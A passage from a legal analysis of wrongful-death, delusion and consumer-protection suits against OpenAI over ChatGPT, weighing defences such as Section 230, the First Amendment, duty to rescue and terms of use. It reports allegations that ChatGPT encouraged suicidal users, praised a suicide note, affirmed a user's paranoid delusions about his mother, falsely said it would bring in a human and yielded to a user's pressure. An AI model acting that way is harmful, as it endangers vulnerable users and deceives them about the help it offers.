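OpenAI would then owe $5 million, and the Raines would have to seek the rest elsewhere, possibly without success. This gives OpenAI a financial reason to argue that Adam had turned to other people and other sources. If the company convinces jurors that others were also at fault, it would owe less even if they find it partly to blame.

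The California Supreme Court decided in *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020) that a defendant who commits an intentional wrong cannot use Proposition 51 in this way. The Raines' lawyers accuse OpenAI of "intentional misconduct" over its self-harm rules. OpenAI could owe the full $10 million in this example if they prove that it meant to cause harm, which takes more than showing that it weakened a safeguard on purpose.

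California law bars a company from defending itself by blaming an AI's autonomy, but the company can still contest causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault.

### Can the terms of use limit what OpenAI owes?

OpenAI also cited the limits on liability in its terms, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Users agree to use ChatGPT at their own risk and not to treat its output as their only source of truth. The terms also cap damages at $100 or what the user paid over the previous year, whichever is more.

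Californian courts enforce some agreements that release a company from liability. In *Madison v. Superior Court* (1988), a scuba student drowned, and an appeals court held that the release he had signed defeated a wrongful death suit. OpenAI could cite the case against the families of adult users. However, a scuba release warns of an obvious physical danger, and few people would read ChatGPT's terms as a warning about suicide.

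The defence has limits even for adults. *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Company* (1964) prevents sellers from disclaiming strict liability for defective products. *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007) prevents disclaimers of liability for gross negligence (an extreme lack of care), at least in recreational activities. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract cannot cap damages for willful injury. The terms are therefore most useful against ordinary negligence claims, and would matter more if a court ruled that ChatGPT is not a product.

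Defences based on OpenAI's terms of use are much weaker against the Raines. California lets people cancel most contracts they made as minors, and if a minor dies, the heirs can cancel them. OpenAI would also have to argue that the Raines' son Adam accepted its terms, while arguing that those terms did not allow him to use ChatGPT without his parents' consent.

### Did OpenAI have a duty to prevent a suicide?

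People generally have no legal duty to rescue a stranger. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors were not liable for the suicide of a 24-year-old man they had counseled. One pastor had told him that a Christian who killed himself would still be saved, but added that it was wrong to think in such terms. The court limited the duty to prevent suicide to those with a closer responsibility for the person, such as a hospital caring for a patient. It also worried that a wider duty would discourage people from counseling those in need.

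This is probably OpenAI's best authority on duty. ChatGPT is not a licensed therapist either, and OpenAI can argue that a broad duty would lead companies to make chatbots refuse any conversation about despair. OpenAI can also cite *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978) against claims that it should have alerted someone, because an appeals court held in that case that even a psychiatrist did not have to warn a suicidal patient's parents.

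The plaintiffs say OpenAI created the danger by selling a chatbot that encouraged suicidal users, so they will reply that they are not suing over a failure to rescue. Their best precedent is *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A radio station had offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to find him forced another driver off the road, killing him. The California Supreme Court held that the station had a duty to avoid creating this risk, even though it had no special relationship with the driver who died.

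So the answer may differ from one message to the next. *Nally* fits complaints that nobody came when Joshua Enneking described his preparations, while *Weirum* fits the complaint that ChatGPT praised Zane Shamblin's suicide note. ChatGPT's promises to bring in a human fall between the two, since OpenAI may have had no duty to send anyone but still had a duty not to let its product falsely say that it would.

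OpenAI has developed its argument about duty in the shooting suits. In September 2026, it asked a Florida court to dismiss a suit over a shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

OpenAI took a similar position on the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) requires psychotherapists in California to protect an identifiable person whom a patient threatens. OpenAI denies that a chatbot developer has any such special duty, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026).

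These motions are a limited guide to the suicide suits. Shooting victims have usually never used ChatGPT, so OpenAI can say it had no relationship with them. Adam Raine, however, was a customer and had told ChatGPT what he was planning. But a judge might be more willing to impose a duty to warn in a shooting case, because the victims had no say in what the shooter did.

### Section 230

Under Section 230, a court cannot treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that comes from "another information content provider". If a stranger's Facebook comment encourages someone to commit suicide, the family can sue the stranger, but usually not Facebook for hosting the comment. OpenAI has pleaded that this law blocks the Raines' claims.

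The word "another" is a problem for OpenAI because the law counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it. When ChatGPT told Adam that he did not owe his parents survival, OpenAI's model composed that sentence rather than passing on a comment someone else had written.

OpenAI can argue that other people supplied the raw material for the model's replies, because it learned language from their writing and responded to what Adam typed. The company could compare the model to the "neutral tools" in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019). There, a federal appeals court protected a website whose software had recommended a discussion group about heroin to a man who later died of an overdose. The California Supreme Court has also read Section 230 broadly, notably in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006).

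But in *Dyroff*, other users had written the posts. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the same federal appeals court held that a website loses its protection when it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. A chatbot that writes an encouraging message contributes all the wording. The argument that it merely rearranges other people's text is weak, because it would also apply to novelists, who learn to write from other people's books.

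OpenAI's argument is better for some replies than others:

- If ChatGPT searches the web and quotes a page word for word, another person supplied the content, and Section 230 may well apply.
- If it summarizes several pages, the answer is uncertain, because the facts come from others but the wording and selection do not.
- If it writes something new about a user's life, Section 230 probably does not apply.

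The families can also try to avoid the question by suing over the design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the same appeals court allowed parents to sue Snapchat over a filter that displayed users' speed, after three young men died in a car crash. The parents did not object to anything another user had posted. Claims about ChatGPT's memory or its lack of a hard stop resemble that case more than claims about its replies do.

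Many lawyers expected Section 230 to be an issue before OpenAI pleaded it. *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters*, a law firm's analysis from before OpenAI filed its answer, asks whether a developer can be a "neutral publisher" of language that its own machine produces. Daily Journal reported in August 2025 that Section 230 does not apply to AI companies in wrongful death cases. That was premature, since no appeals court had decided the question. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch had suggested much the same in a non-binding remark at a 2023 hearing about YouTube.

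Plaintiffs now anticipate this defence, as the family suing over the Florida State shooting did in their complaint (News4Jax, 2026).

### The First Amendment

OpenAI also appears to have raised the First Amendment in the Florida State case. In October 2026, the victim's widow told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The defence can apply in private suits as well as criminal cases, because a court that awards damages for speech uses the state's power to punish it. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), filed in the Character.AI case, mentions the free-speech group's work against civil suits that threaten free speech.

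*McCollum v. CBS* (1988) is the closest Californian precedent for OpenAI. A 19-year-old shot himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne, and his parents blamed Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution". An appeals court held that the First Amendment protected the music because it was neither aimed at nor likely to produce an imminent suicide. The court also found that Osbourne and CBS owed the young man no duty of care.

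OpenAI can argue that a conversation about suicide has the same protection as a song about it. But the court in *McCollum* noted that Osbourne had recorded the song years earlier and had no live interaction with the listener. The families can use that distinction, because ChatGPT answered Zane Shamblin for hours after he said that he meant to die that night.

*Weirum* helps the families here too. The radio station also claimed free-speech protection, and the court replied that the First Amendment does not excuse physical injury merely because someone caused it with words.

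Two criminal cases about people who encouraged suicide are even closer to the facts of these lawsuits. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the highest court in Massachusetts rejected a young woman's free-speech defence and upheld her involuntary manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend to go through with his suicide. *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014) concerned a man who had posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged people to kill themselves. Minnesota's highest court held that the state could punish "assisting" a suicide, including with words, but not "advising" or "encouraging" one.

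California's section 401(a), which several families rely on, uses the words "aids, advises, or encourages". If a California court followed Minnesota, those families would have to focus more on the practical help ChatGPT allegedly gave than on its encouragement. That would be easier for Amaurie Lacey's father, whose evidence is mostly about information, than for the Shamblins.

OpenAI would also have to show that ChatGPT's replies are speech at all, which the judge in the Character.AI case was not ready to accept. This defence conflicts with Section 230, which requires OpenAI to attribute the replies to someone else, because the free-speech defence works best if the replies express something OpenAI chose to say. A defendant can plead both, though a judge or jury may find the combination odd. OpenAI could also rely on its users' right to receive information, whoever the speaker is.

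### Should these cases be in California?

OpenAI has also tried to move or delay cases. In March 2026, it asked a federal court in San Francisco to dismiss or pause a suit over a murder-suicide. It argued that the suit would waste resources by duplicating the coordinated state cases, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case* (2026). Judge Richard Seeborg refused because he doubted that the state case would resolve the federal one, Courthouse News reported.

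In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions arguing that the Tumbler Ridge suits belong in British Columbia. The company pointed out that the witnesses and records are there, and that the cases involve local policing, gun laws and mental health care (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

This could matter to Allan Brooks, who lives in Ontario, and Kristie Carrier, whose daughter died in Montreal. In *Stangvik v. Shiley* (1991), the California Supreme Court upheld a decision to pause Scandinavian families' lawsuits over heart valves that a California company had designed and made, so that the families could sue at home. The families had argued that the important decisions happened in California, and Brooks and Carrier could make much the same argument. Canadian courts also cap damages for pain and suffering at roughly half a million Canadian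 dollars. But OpenAI's argument would be weaker against Brooks than in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because his evidence is mostly his chat log and OpenAI's records, and he wants to sue in California.

### The memorial records and the sealed chats

OpenAI published *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) on the day it filed its answer to the Raines' lawsuit. The company promised to start with the facts, make its case respectfully, and treat private information sensitively. It also said that the family's original complaint had quoted "selective portions" of Adam's chats, and that its own answer included "difficult facts" about his mental health and life.

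Two months earlier, OpenAI had asked the Raines for footage of Adam's memorial services and lists of the people who attended and the people who had supervised him. Edelson accused the company of going after grieving parents.

Parts of the request have an ordinary legal purpose. In California, each side can ask for material that may lead to relevant evidence, subject to people's right to privacy. Adam's teachers and coaches may know how he was doing before he used ChatGPT, which bears on whether ChatGPT caused his death. OpenAI might also blame them for missing the warning signs. Because his parents are claiming for the loss of his company, friends of the family could testify about how close he and his parents were.

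The memorial footage is much harder to justify. It would mainly show grief, and California does not allow damages for grief in a wrongful death case. A eulogy might describe Adam's state of mind, but OpenAI could ask the speaker about that without watching the service. Many people on the attendance list presumably came only to mourn and knew nothing useful.

On 17 December, OpenAI updated its post to say that it would keep to its principles, "including by only seeking information that's relevant to the case". It did not mention the memorial services.

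The update also covered the chat transcripts, which OpenAI had submitted to the court under seal, citing their sensitivity. The Raines chose to keep only part of them secret. Their willingness to let the public see more of the context weakens OpenAI's complaint about selective quotation.

OpenAI also wanted to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats confidential, citing privacy, a continuing police investigation and a federal law on electronic communications. Judge Jacqueline Corley rejected most of its proposed redactions, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). She noted that neither the Canadian police nor any other public body in British Columbia had asked her to seal the chats.

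After more of the record became public, IT之家 reported that OpenAI had accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively from the chats and said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These totals, like OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals for Adam Raine, don't show what ChatGPT wrote in its other replies.

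## How do later suits extend the claims?

The first eight suits concern harm to the person using ChatGPT. Some later suits concern harm to people who never used it, such as a woman whose son killed her, and nine states are suing over what OpenAI told the public about its safety. These differences affect which of OpenAI's defences can work and what the plaintiffs must prove.

### The killing of Suzanne Adams

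Police say Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in early August 2025. They lived together in Greenwich, Connecticut. Adams's estate sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Microsoft in San Francisco that December, in *First County Bank v. OpenAI*. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes it as the first suit to link a chatbot to a homicide and the first wrongful death suit over a chatbot to target Microsoft.

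ChatGPT agreed with Soelberg that his printer was a surveillance device, that his mother, Adams, was monitoring him, and that she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents. *Office of the Attorney General, State of Florida v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026) describes Adams getting annoyed when her son shut off the printer. ChatGPT treated this ordinary irritation as evidence against her, calling it "disproportionate and aligned with someone protecting a surveillance asset".

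Soelberg posted hours of video of his chats on YouTube, but none of the public chats shows him discussing killing his mother or himself. His mother's estate says OpenAI has refused to provide the full history. This puts the estate in a weaker position than the Raines, who found their son's conversations on his devices. The estate also alleges that ChatGPT never suggested he see a mental health professional, though the estate could only check the chats it has.

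Some of OpenAI's defences don't work against Adams's estate. She didn't use ChatGPT, so she could not have misused it, and she never accepted the terms of use. California has let bystanders sue over defective products since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), in which the state's Supreme Court reasoned that they may deserve more protection than buyers, who have a chance to inspect the product.

OpenAI can counter that Soelberg's crime was the real cause of Adams's death. The estate will have to show that violence against someone like Adams was foreseeable. It can cite the radio station case, *Weirum*, in which the man who died was also a bystander, but the teenagers there were driving recklessly and did not mean to kill anyone. Even if the estate wins, a jury could assign most of the fault to Soelberg, which would greatly reduce what OpenAI and Microsoft owe for the loss of Adams's companionship.

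The estate accuses Microsoft of approving GPT-4o's release "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated". Helping to decide on the release might make Microsoft liable, whereas investing in OpenAI alone probably would not. Microsoft did not immediately respond to the reporters. OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and listed its recent safety improvements, but did not address the merits of the allegations. Soelberg's own estate is also suing, in a federal case that a judge allowed to proceed in April 2026, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*.

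### The woman who warned OpenAI

A San Francisco woman sued OpenAI in April 2026 over her former partner's use of ChatGPT. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) describes him as a 53-year-old entrepreneur who became convinced he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. ChatGPT allegedly told him that powerful forces were watching him. When Doe urged him to see a mental health professional, he replied that ChatGPT had scored him "a level 10 in sanity".

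After she ended the relationship, he had ChatGPT write dozens of reports about her in the style of psychological assessments. One gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and her 26%. Some purportedly followed a nonexistent citation style related to the American Psychological Association's. He sent such reports to her family, friends, colleagues and clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026).

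Doe has a simpler argument about causation than the families do, at least for the harassment. The families have to show that ChatGPT's words changed what a user did, whereas ChatGPT wrote the documents that humiliated Doe. OpenAI can answer that an angry man could have written accusations himself. Her lawyers say he could not have produced such long, official-looking documents so quickly without GPT-4o.

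The most serious allegations concern what OpenAI did with his account:

1. In August 2025, OpenAI's software flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated the account.
2. A member of the safety team reviewed it the next day and decided that the deactivation was a mistake. The account contained a chat titled "Violence list expansion" and named people he was targeting.
3. On 13 November, Doe reported him to OpenAI as her stalker. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and promised appropriate action, but she says it did nothing.
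4. In January 2026, police arrested him. He faced four felony counts, involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon, but a court found him unfit to stand trial.

Doe uses these events to support a claim of negligent entrustment, which the first eight suits do not make. It applies when someone supplies a dangerous thing to a person they know, or should know, is likely to misuse it, such as by lending a car to a drunk friend. In the suicide suits, the evidence of what OpenAI knew about a particular user is mostly automated flags, but Doe alleges that one employee made a decision about this man's account and another answered her warning. Her suit is also closer to *Tarasoff*, the case about a threatened woman, than a suit over a mass shooting would be, because she is an identifiable victim.

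Her suit has weaknesses. She does not have his chat logs, so her lawyers rely on the reports, his emails and his descriptions of the conversations. The lawyers open by saying that OpenAI designed GPT-4o "to never say no", but they quote an email in which he complains that ChatGPT used to tell him he was "metabolically broken". He says it changed its view only after "thousands of hours" of input. This suggests the chatbot gave in under pressure, which is still a serious fault.

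It is also uncertain whether GPT-4o wrote every report. GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, and he was still using ChatGPT that November. He had a Pro subscription, so he could have kept choosing GPT-4o, but only the logs can show whether he did.

When Doe sued, she said OpenAI had still not suspended his access. A court order has since blocked his account. The order gives her some protection, though he could try to open another account. It does not decide whether OpenAI is liable for what happened earlier.

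For OpenAI's position, Daily Journal quoted the company's October 2025 post about its mental health safeguards. The post does not explain why an employee restored the account. Tauler, an outside lawyer, told the newspaper that the complaint appeared to be "cribbing" from the litigation over social media addiction. That may be a fair description of the product claims, but the entrustment claim depends on how OpenAI handled one man.

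### Users who were already ill or in crisis

Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian, sued on 1 July 2026. He says he had told ChatGPT that he had bipolar disorder, whereas lawyers for Jacob Irwin, Allan Brooks and Darian DeCruise deny that their clients had any relevant psychiatric history. According to Tech Justice Law, Lines alleges that GPT-4o reinforced his delusions anyway, at points affirming his suspicion that he was a messiah. He survived what his lawyers call a near-death experience, and his family then learned how dependent on ChatGPT he had become.

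The diagnosis makes it harder for Lines to blame ChatGPT for his illness, but easier to argue that OpenAI should have protected him. Drug labels often carry warnings for people with a particular condition, and Lines can argue that ChatGPT had the information it needed to warn him. OpenAI could have made ChatGPT respond more skeptically when someone with a history of bipolar disorder says he might be the messiah. It would not have had to restrict everyone who mentions the disorder, most of whom want help with ordinary things.

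Alice Carrier was also in obvious danger. Her mother, Kristie, sued on 11 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) begins with "Trying Again Together", the title GPT-4o gave to Alice's chats about attempting suicide in the days before her death. If the title refers to suicide, OpenAI's software had identified the subject well enough to name the conversation after it, and the title makes ChatGPT sound like a participant in the attempt. But Alice had been quarreling with her partner, and the title could also refer to a couple making up. The messages just before ChatGPT produced the title should show which reading is right.

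Paul Hebert's suit concerns psychological harm to a living user. He filed it in May 2026, making six claims over his use of GPT-4o, and traces his injury to events in May 2025. He told Tech Observer that "the legal theory is mine". Of these cases, his is the closest to a claim about dependency without psychosis, but the label fits imperfectly because he describes a distinct crisis, not just an attachment that grew too strong. OpenAI had not commented publicly on the suit.

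A claim purely about dependency would be harder to win than most of the others. In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), the California Supreme Court held that there is no general duty to avoid carelessly causing emotional distress. A plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant broke some other duty, and without a physical injury the distress normally has to be serious. If courts accepted ordinary overreliance as an injury, they would have to separate harmful dependence from habitual use of a product that someone finds helpful, and many thousands of people could sue.

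### Which suits from October 2026 concern GPT-4o?

The death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who lived in Lebanon, probably had little to do with GPT-4o. According to Focal News, he began using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. He would have been about 12 then, possibly under OpenAI's minimum age of 13.

Mathias's father, Charbel, says the conversations changed after his son mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher. ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and allegedly persuaded Mathias that life was suffering and death was freedom. In late March 2026, Mathias asked it whether he should kill himself. His father alleges that ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert anyone, and that it romanticized the deaths of ancient philosophers. On 22 April, Mathias said he wanted to schedule posts to appear after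 his death, and ChatGPT allegedly helped.

OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Mathias's father describes "a few conversations" over three months, so the earliest could have happened while paying subscribers could still choose GPT-4o. The most damaging ones came later and must have been with another model, presumably one from the GPT-5 family.

| User | Model |
|---|---|
| Stein-Erik Soelberg | GPT-4o, according to his mother's estate |
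| Jane Doe's former partner | GPT-4o at first; later reports uncertain |
| Alice Carrier, Michael Lines and Paul Hebert | GPT-4o, according to the suits |
| Mathias Habib | Not GPT-4o in the final weeks |
| Mariah Hill and Garrett Works | Unclear |

Hill and Works also sued in October and say ChatGPT made them psychotic over several months. Hill had wanted to communicate with a dead loved one, while Works wanted a reliable source of information. In its announcement, Tech Justice Law gives no model or dates for either of them. It says the coordinated cases, which these suits are expected to join, concern "GPT-4o's design and deployment", but that does not establish that Hill or Works used the model. The same is true of James Gates, who filed a fourth private suit that Bernard and Hendrix list from that week.

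The evidence about GPT-4o's rushed launch and the April 2025 update is of little direct use to the Habibs, who need evidence about the newer model and its tests. But by March 2026 OpenAI had been defending suicide suits for seven months, had published its own findings about unsafe replies and had begun predicting users' ages, so it can hardly say it had not considered the danger to a teenager. If the Habibs' allegations are true, they also weaken any claim that OpenAI solved the problem by replacing GPT-4o.

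Mathias had no history of mental illness, according to his lawyers, and the police found no family or emotional cause. This makes his case unusual among the suicides, though he may have had problems nobody knew about. His father also notes that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. That is weak evidence by itself, because "flourishing" is a common translation of "eudaimonia", a central idea in ancient ethics, and both words would come up repeatedly in any conversation about it. The question about whether he should kill himself matters far more, and the case may depend on exactly how ChatGPT answered it.

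Focal News reports that OpenAI has argued in court filings that ChatGPT is a service, a defence that would apply whichever model Mathias used.

### Why the states' suits are different

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. Eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety, according to The Express Tribune's *Eight US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026).

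Under Florida's consumer protection law, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. The state therefore does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular suicide. It can use the deaths of Adam Raine and Zane Shamblin as evidence of a danger that OpenAI failed to disclose, even if a California jury later decides ChatGPT did not cause either one.

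| | A user's family | A third party | A state suing over deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must prove what caused a particular injury? | Yes | Yes, often including why someone else's crime was foreseeable | No |
| Do ChatGPT's terms of use matter? | Possibly, for adult users | Hardly | Hardly, except as evidence of what OpenAI disclosed |
| Can OpenAI use Section 230? | Disputed | Disputed | Weak, because OpenAI wrote its own advertising |
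| Where does the money go? | To the family | To the victim or heirs | Penalties to the state; perhaps refunds to consumers |

The First Amendment is also less useful to OpenAI here, because it does not protect misleading advertising. But Florida has to identify statements that were misleading. A promise that safety is "core to our mission" is so vague that a judge may treat it as ordinary sales talk. An assurance to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers is more specific, and Florida can compare it with how the product behaved. OpenAI can point to its warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, although parents learn little about the risk of suicide from a general warning about errors.

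Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and "willful" includes cases where a company should have known that its conduct was deceptive or unfair. The Florida Attorney General alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 use ChatGPT in the state. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. It could count far fewer, for example by treating one advertisement as one violation however many people saw it.

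Florida also accuses OpenAI of unfair practices, collecting children's data without proper consent and creating a public nuisance. Some of these claims depend more on actual harm than the deception claim does. Florida's lawyers handle some evidence carelessly. They write that ChatGPT "never refused to participate" in Adam Raine's discussions, but his parents' complaint describes it resisting one of his questions and giving him crisis resources. They also present Steven Adler's figures for a single conversation as if they covered all of ChatGPT's messages to Allan Brooks.

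The other eight states make similar claims about safety and children's data, but their suits go well beyond GPT-4o. Bernard and Hendrix write that the states cite OpenAI's former non-profit structure and an unfulfilled promise of computing power for safety research as parts of a "façade of safety". The suits also cover OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and Iowa makes a separate claim over how the company tested them. A court could therefore rule against OpenAI in one of these cases without ruling on GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used.

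OpenAI responded to the eight states that it has built safety protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to do so, according to Arab News' *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). Those protections are relevant to an order about OpenAI's future conduct, but adding them in late 2025 does not make earlier advertising accurate. In Florida's separate criminal investigation of the shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had given only factual answers, Faegre Drinker reports. That is a reasonable defense of an answer about when a building is busy, but it does little to address the claim that OpenAI called a dangerous product safe.

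## Where do the cases stand in court?

As of 5 December 2026, no court has decided whether OpenAI is legally responsible for any of the deaths or delusions that plaintiffs blame on GPT-4o. One San Francisco judge oversees most of the private suits. There is no public report of a ruling on a demurrer, a trial date or a settlement. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* describes the families as learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

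### What coordination does

Coordination brings similar civil cases from different California counties before one judge. The Judicial Council of California's *Civil Case Coordination Policies Summation* (2024) sets out the procedure for complex cases. Someone petitions the state's Chief Justice, who assigns a motion judge to decide whether the cases belong together. If that judge decides they do, the Chief Justice assigns a trial judge to run them. In the ChatGPT cases, Judge Stephen Murphy was the motion judge, and Judge Ethan Schulman is the trial judge.

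With one judge in charge, an OpenAI engineer can answer the lawyers' questions once instead of in every case, and the company gets one ruling on a legal point that all the suits share. Each family keeps its own suit, lawyers and claim for damages, and the cases can be tried separately and in different courthouses.

In a class action, by contrast, a few people sue on behalf of a larger group, and the result binds everyone in the group who has not opted out. Bernard and Hendrix list a proposed class action against OpenAI, filed on 13 October 2026 for a mother and her two children, over how the company acquired children's data. Such a claim can suit a class action because a company may collect data from many children in much the same way. The GPT-4o suits would fit badly because each depends heavily on what ChatGPT wrote to one person and what else was happening in that person's life. Since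 those suits are separate, Amaurie Lacey's father can still win his if the Raines lose theirs at trial.

Murphy did not order the suits merged into a single case with one trial and verdict. Consolidation can have that effect, and some headlines use the word for these suits, including The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*.

### The petition and its opponents

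The lawyers behind the seven November suits filed their petition on 14 November 2025, eight days after they sued. They also asked the court to include the Raines' case, although they did not represent the Raines. They called the group "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation", but the court named it "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". The court's title does not mean that it has found ChatGPT to be a product.

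The Judicial Council assigned a motion judge in December, according to Kerschner, Ross and Gibbons (2026), in *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. California law told him what to weigh:

- whether the questions the cases share outweigh the ones they don't
- what is convenient for the parties, witnesses and lawyers
- how far each case has got
- the burden on the courts
- the risk of contradictory rulings
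- whether the cases would settle without coordination

The lawyers wrote that the eight cases had no "appreciable differences" apart from the ages, the deaths and a few of the claims. That is hard to accept, because Allan Brooks was apparently well before his delusion and never went to hospital, while Adam Raine had been suicidal for years.

But California's appeals courts have set a low bar for coordination, as two cases in the petition show. In *McGhan Medical v. Superior Court* (1992), a judge had refused to coordinate about 600 suits over breast implants because the makers, designs and injuries differed. The appeals court disagreed and said the judge in charge could separate out any unusual case later. In *Ford Motor Warranty Cases* (2017), another judge had kept about 460 suits out of a coordinated group because each car had its own repair history, and the appeals court overruled that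 decision too. The eight ChatGPT suits are much more alike than the suits in either case because they all concern one AI model.

OpenAI filed a brief supporting the petition, which most of the people suing it also supported. If the petition was granted, OpenAI's staff would testify fewer times, and no other judge in the group could contradict a ruling in its favor. OpenAI had also asked the court to pause proceedings. It presumably decided that these benefits were worth making weaker claims cheaper to bring.

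The Raines and First County Bank, which is suing over the killing of Suzanne Adams, opposed the petition. Edelson PC represents the Raines and, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the bank. Murphy's order records their opposition but doesn't give their reasons.

The Raines' most likely reason is delay. They sued ten weeks before the November plaintiffs, and OpenAI answered their complaint on 25 November. According to the petition, discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, had not begun in any of the eight cases. That seems wrong, because OpenAI had already asked the Raines for records of their son's memorial services. Their case was probably the most advanced, so a pause would set them back the most.

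First County Bank could have argued that its case was different because Adams had never used ChatGPT and the bank was suing Microsoft as well as OpenAI. Under *McGhan*, though, such differences are a reason to treat a case separately within the group, not to exclude it.

### Murphy's order

Murphy heard the petition on 30 January 2026 and granted it in a written order on 3 February. Five of the twelve cases it covers came from Los Angeles, five from San Francisco, and one each from San Diego and Alameda County. He recommended San Francisco as the site.

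He also named the First Appellate District, the state appeals court for the San Francisco area, to review rulings in the grouped cases. If the First District published a decision on whether ChatGPT is a product, trial judges throughout California would have to follow it in other cases too, unless another state appeals court had disagreed with it.

The order paused all twelve cases until a trial judge took over. Until then, nobody could file a motion about discovery or pursue a challenge to a complaint. The two sides still had to try in good faith to settle any dispute over evidence already requested. Murphy canceled a hearing set for 19 February on OpenAI's own request for a pause, because his order had made it unnecessary.

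### Ten, eleven, twelve or thirteen cases?

Reports from early 2026 disagree about how many cases the San Francisco Superior Court had grouped. The notes in the court's order explain most of the disagreement, because they give the date Murphy received notice of each added case.

| Date | What happened | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2025 | The lawyers file the petition | 8 |
| 2 January 2026 | Notice of First County Bank's case | 9 |
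| 26 January | Notice of Darian DeCruise's case and *Gray v. OpenAI* | 11 |
| 29 January | Notice of *Jacquez v. OpenAI* | 12 |

The lawyers also emailed Murphy a spreadsheet that listed a thirteenth case, brought by Taylor Rose Knowlton. He left it out because he saw no sign that they had given proper notice of it, and said they could raise it with the trial judge.

Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) puts the number of coordinated cases at thirteen. It came out the day before the written order, so its count probably includes Knowlton. The order itself gives twelve, as does MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). MLex calls all twelve wrongful death suits, but DeCruise, Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin are alive. A count of eleven would have been right from 26 to 28 January.

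Twelve is the safest count of cases for February 2026. In March, however, Mealey's reported in *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) that the Judicial Council had agreed to coordinate "an initial batch of 10 actions". The running total was never ten, because two notices arrived on the same day. The council may have dealt with two of the cases separately, or the figure of ten may be a mistake.

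### The group under Judge Schulman

Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* confirms that the Judicial Council ordered the coordination and placed the cases in San Francisco. Schulman was in charge by July. Murphy's pause was to last only until a trial judge took over, so it should have ended by then unless Schulman extended it.

At a hearing on 24 July, the plaintiffs' lawyers told Schulman that the existing suits, about two dozen, could grow to 50 or more. Swift reported that the judge was beginning to plan for litigation that could last years. Less than two weeks later, Schulman approved the plaintiffs' leadership team. The Lanier Law Firm counted 19 coordinated suits when it announced Rachel Lanier's role on that team. Both figures could be right, because a new suit does not join the coordinated group automatically and some of the two dozen may still have been waiting to join.

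Focal News reported 33 suits in the group on 1 December. If the group grew from 19 to 33 in about four months and continues at that pace, it will reach 50 in the spring of 2027. The lawyers' forecast was plausible, though they had an incentive to make the group sound large.

### What has to happen before a trial?

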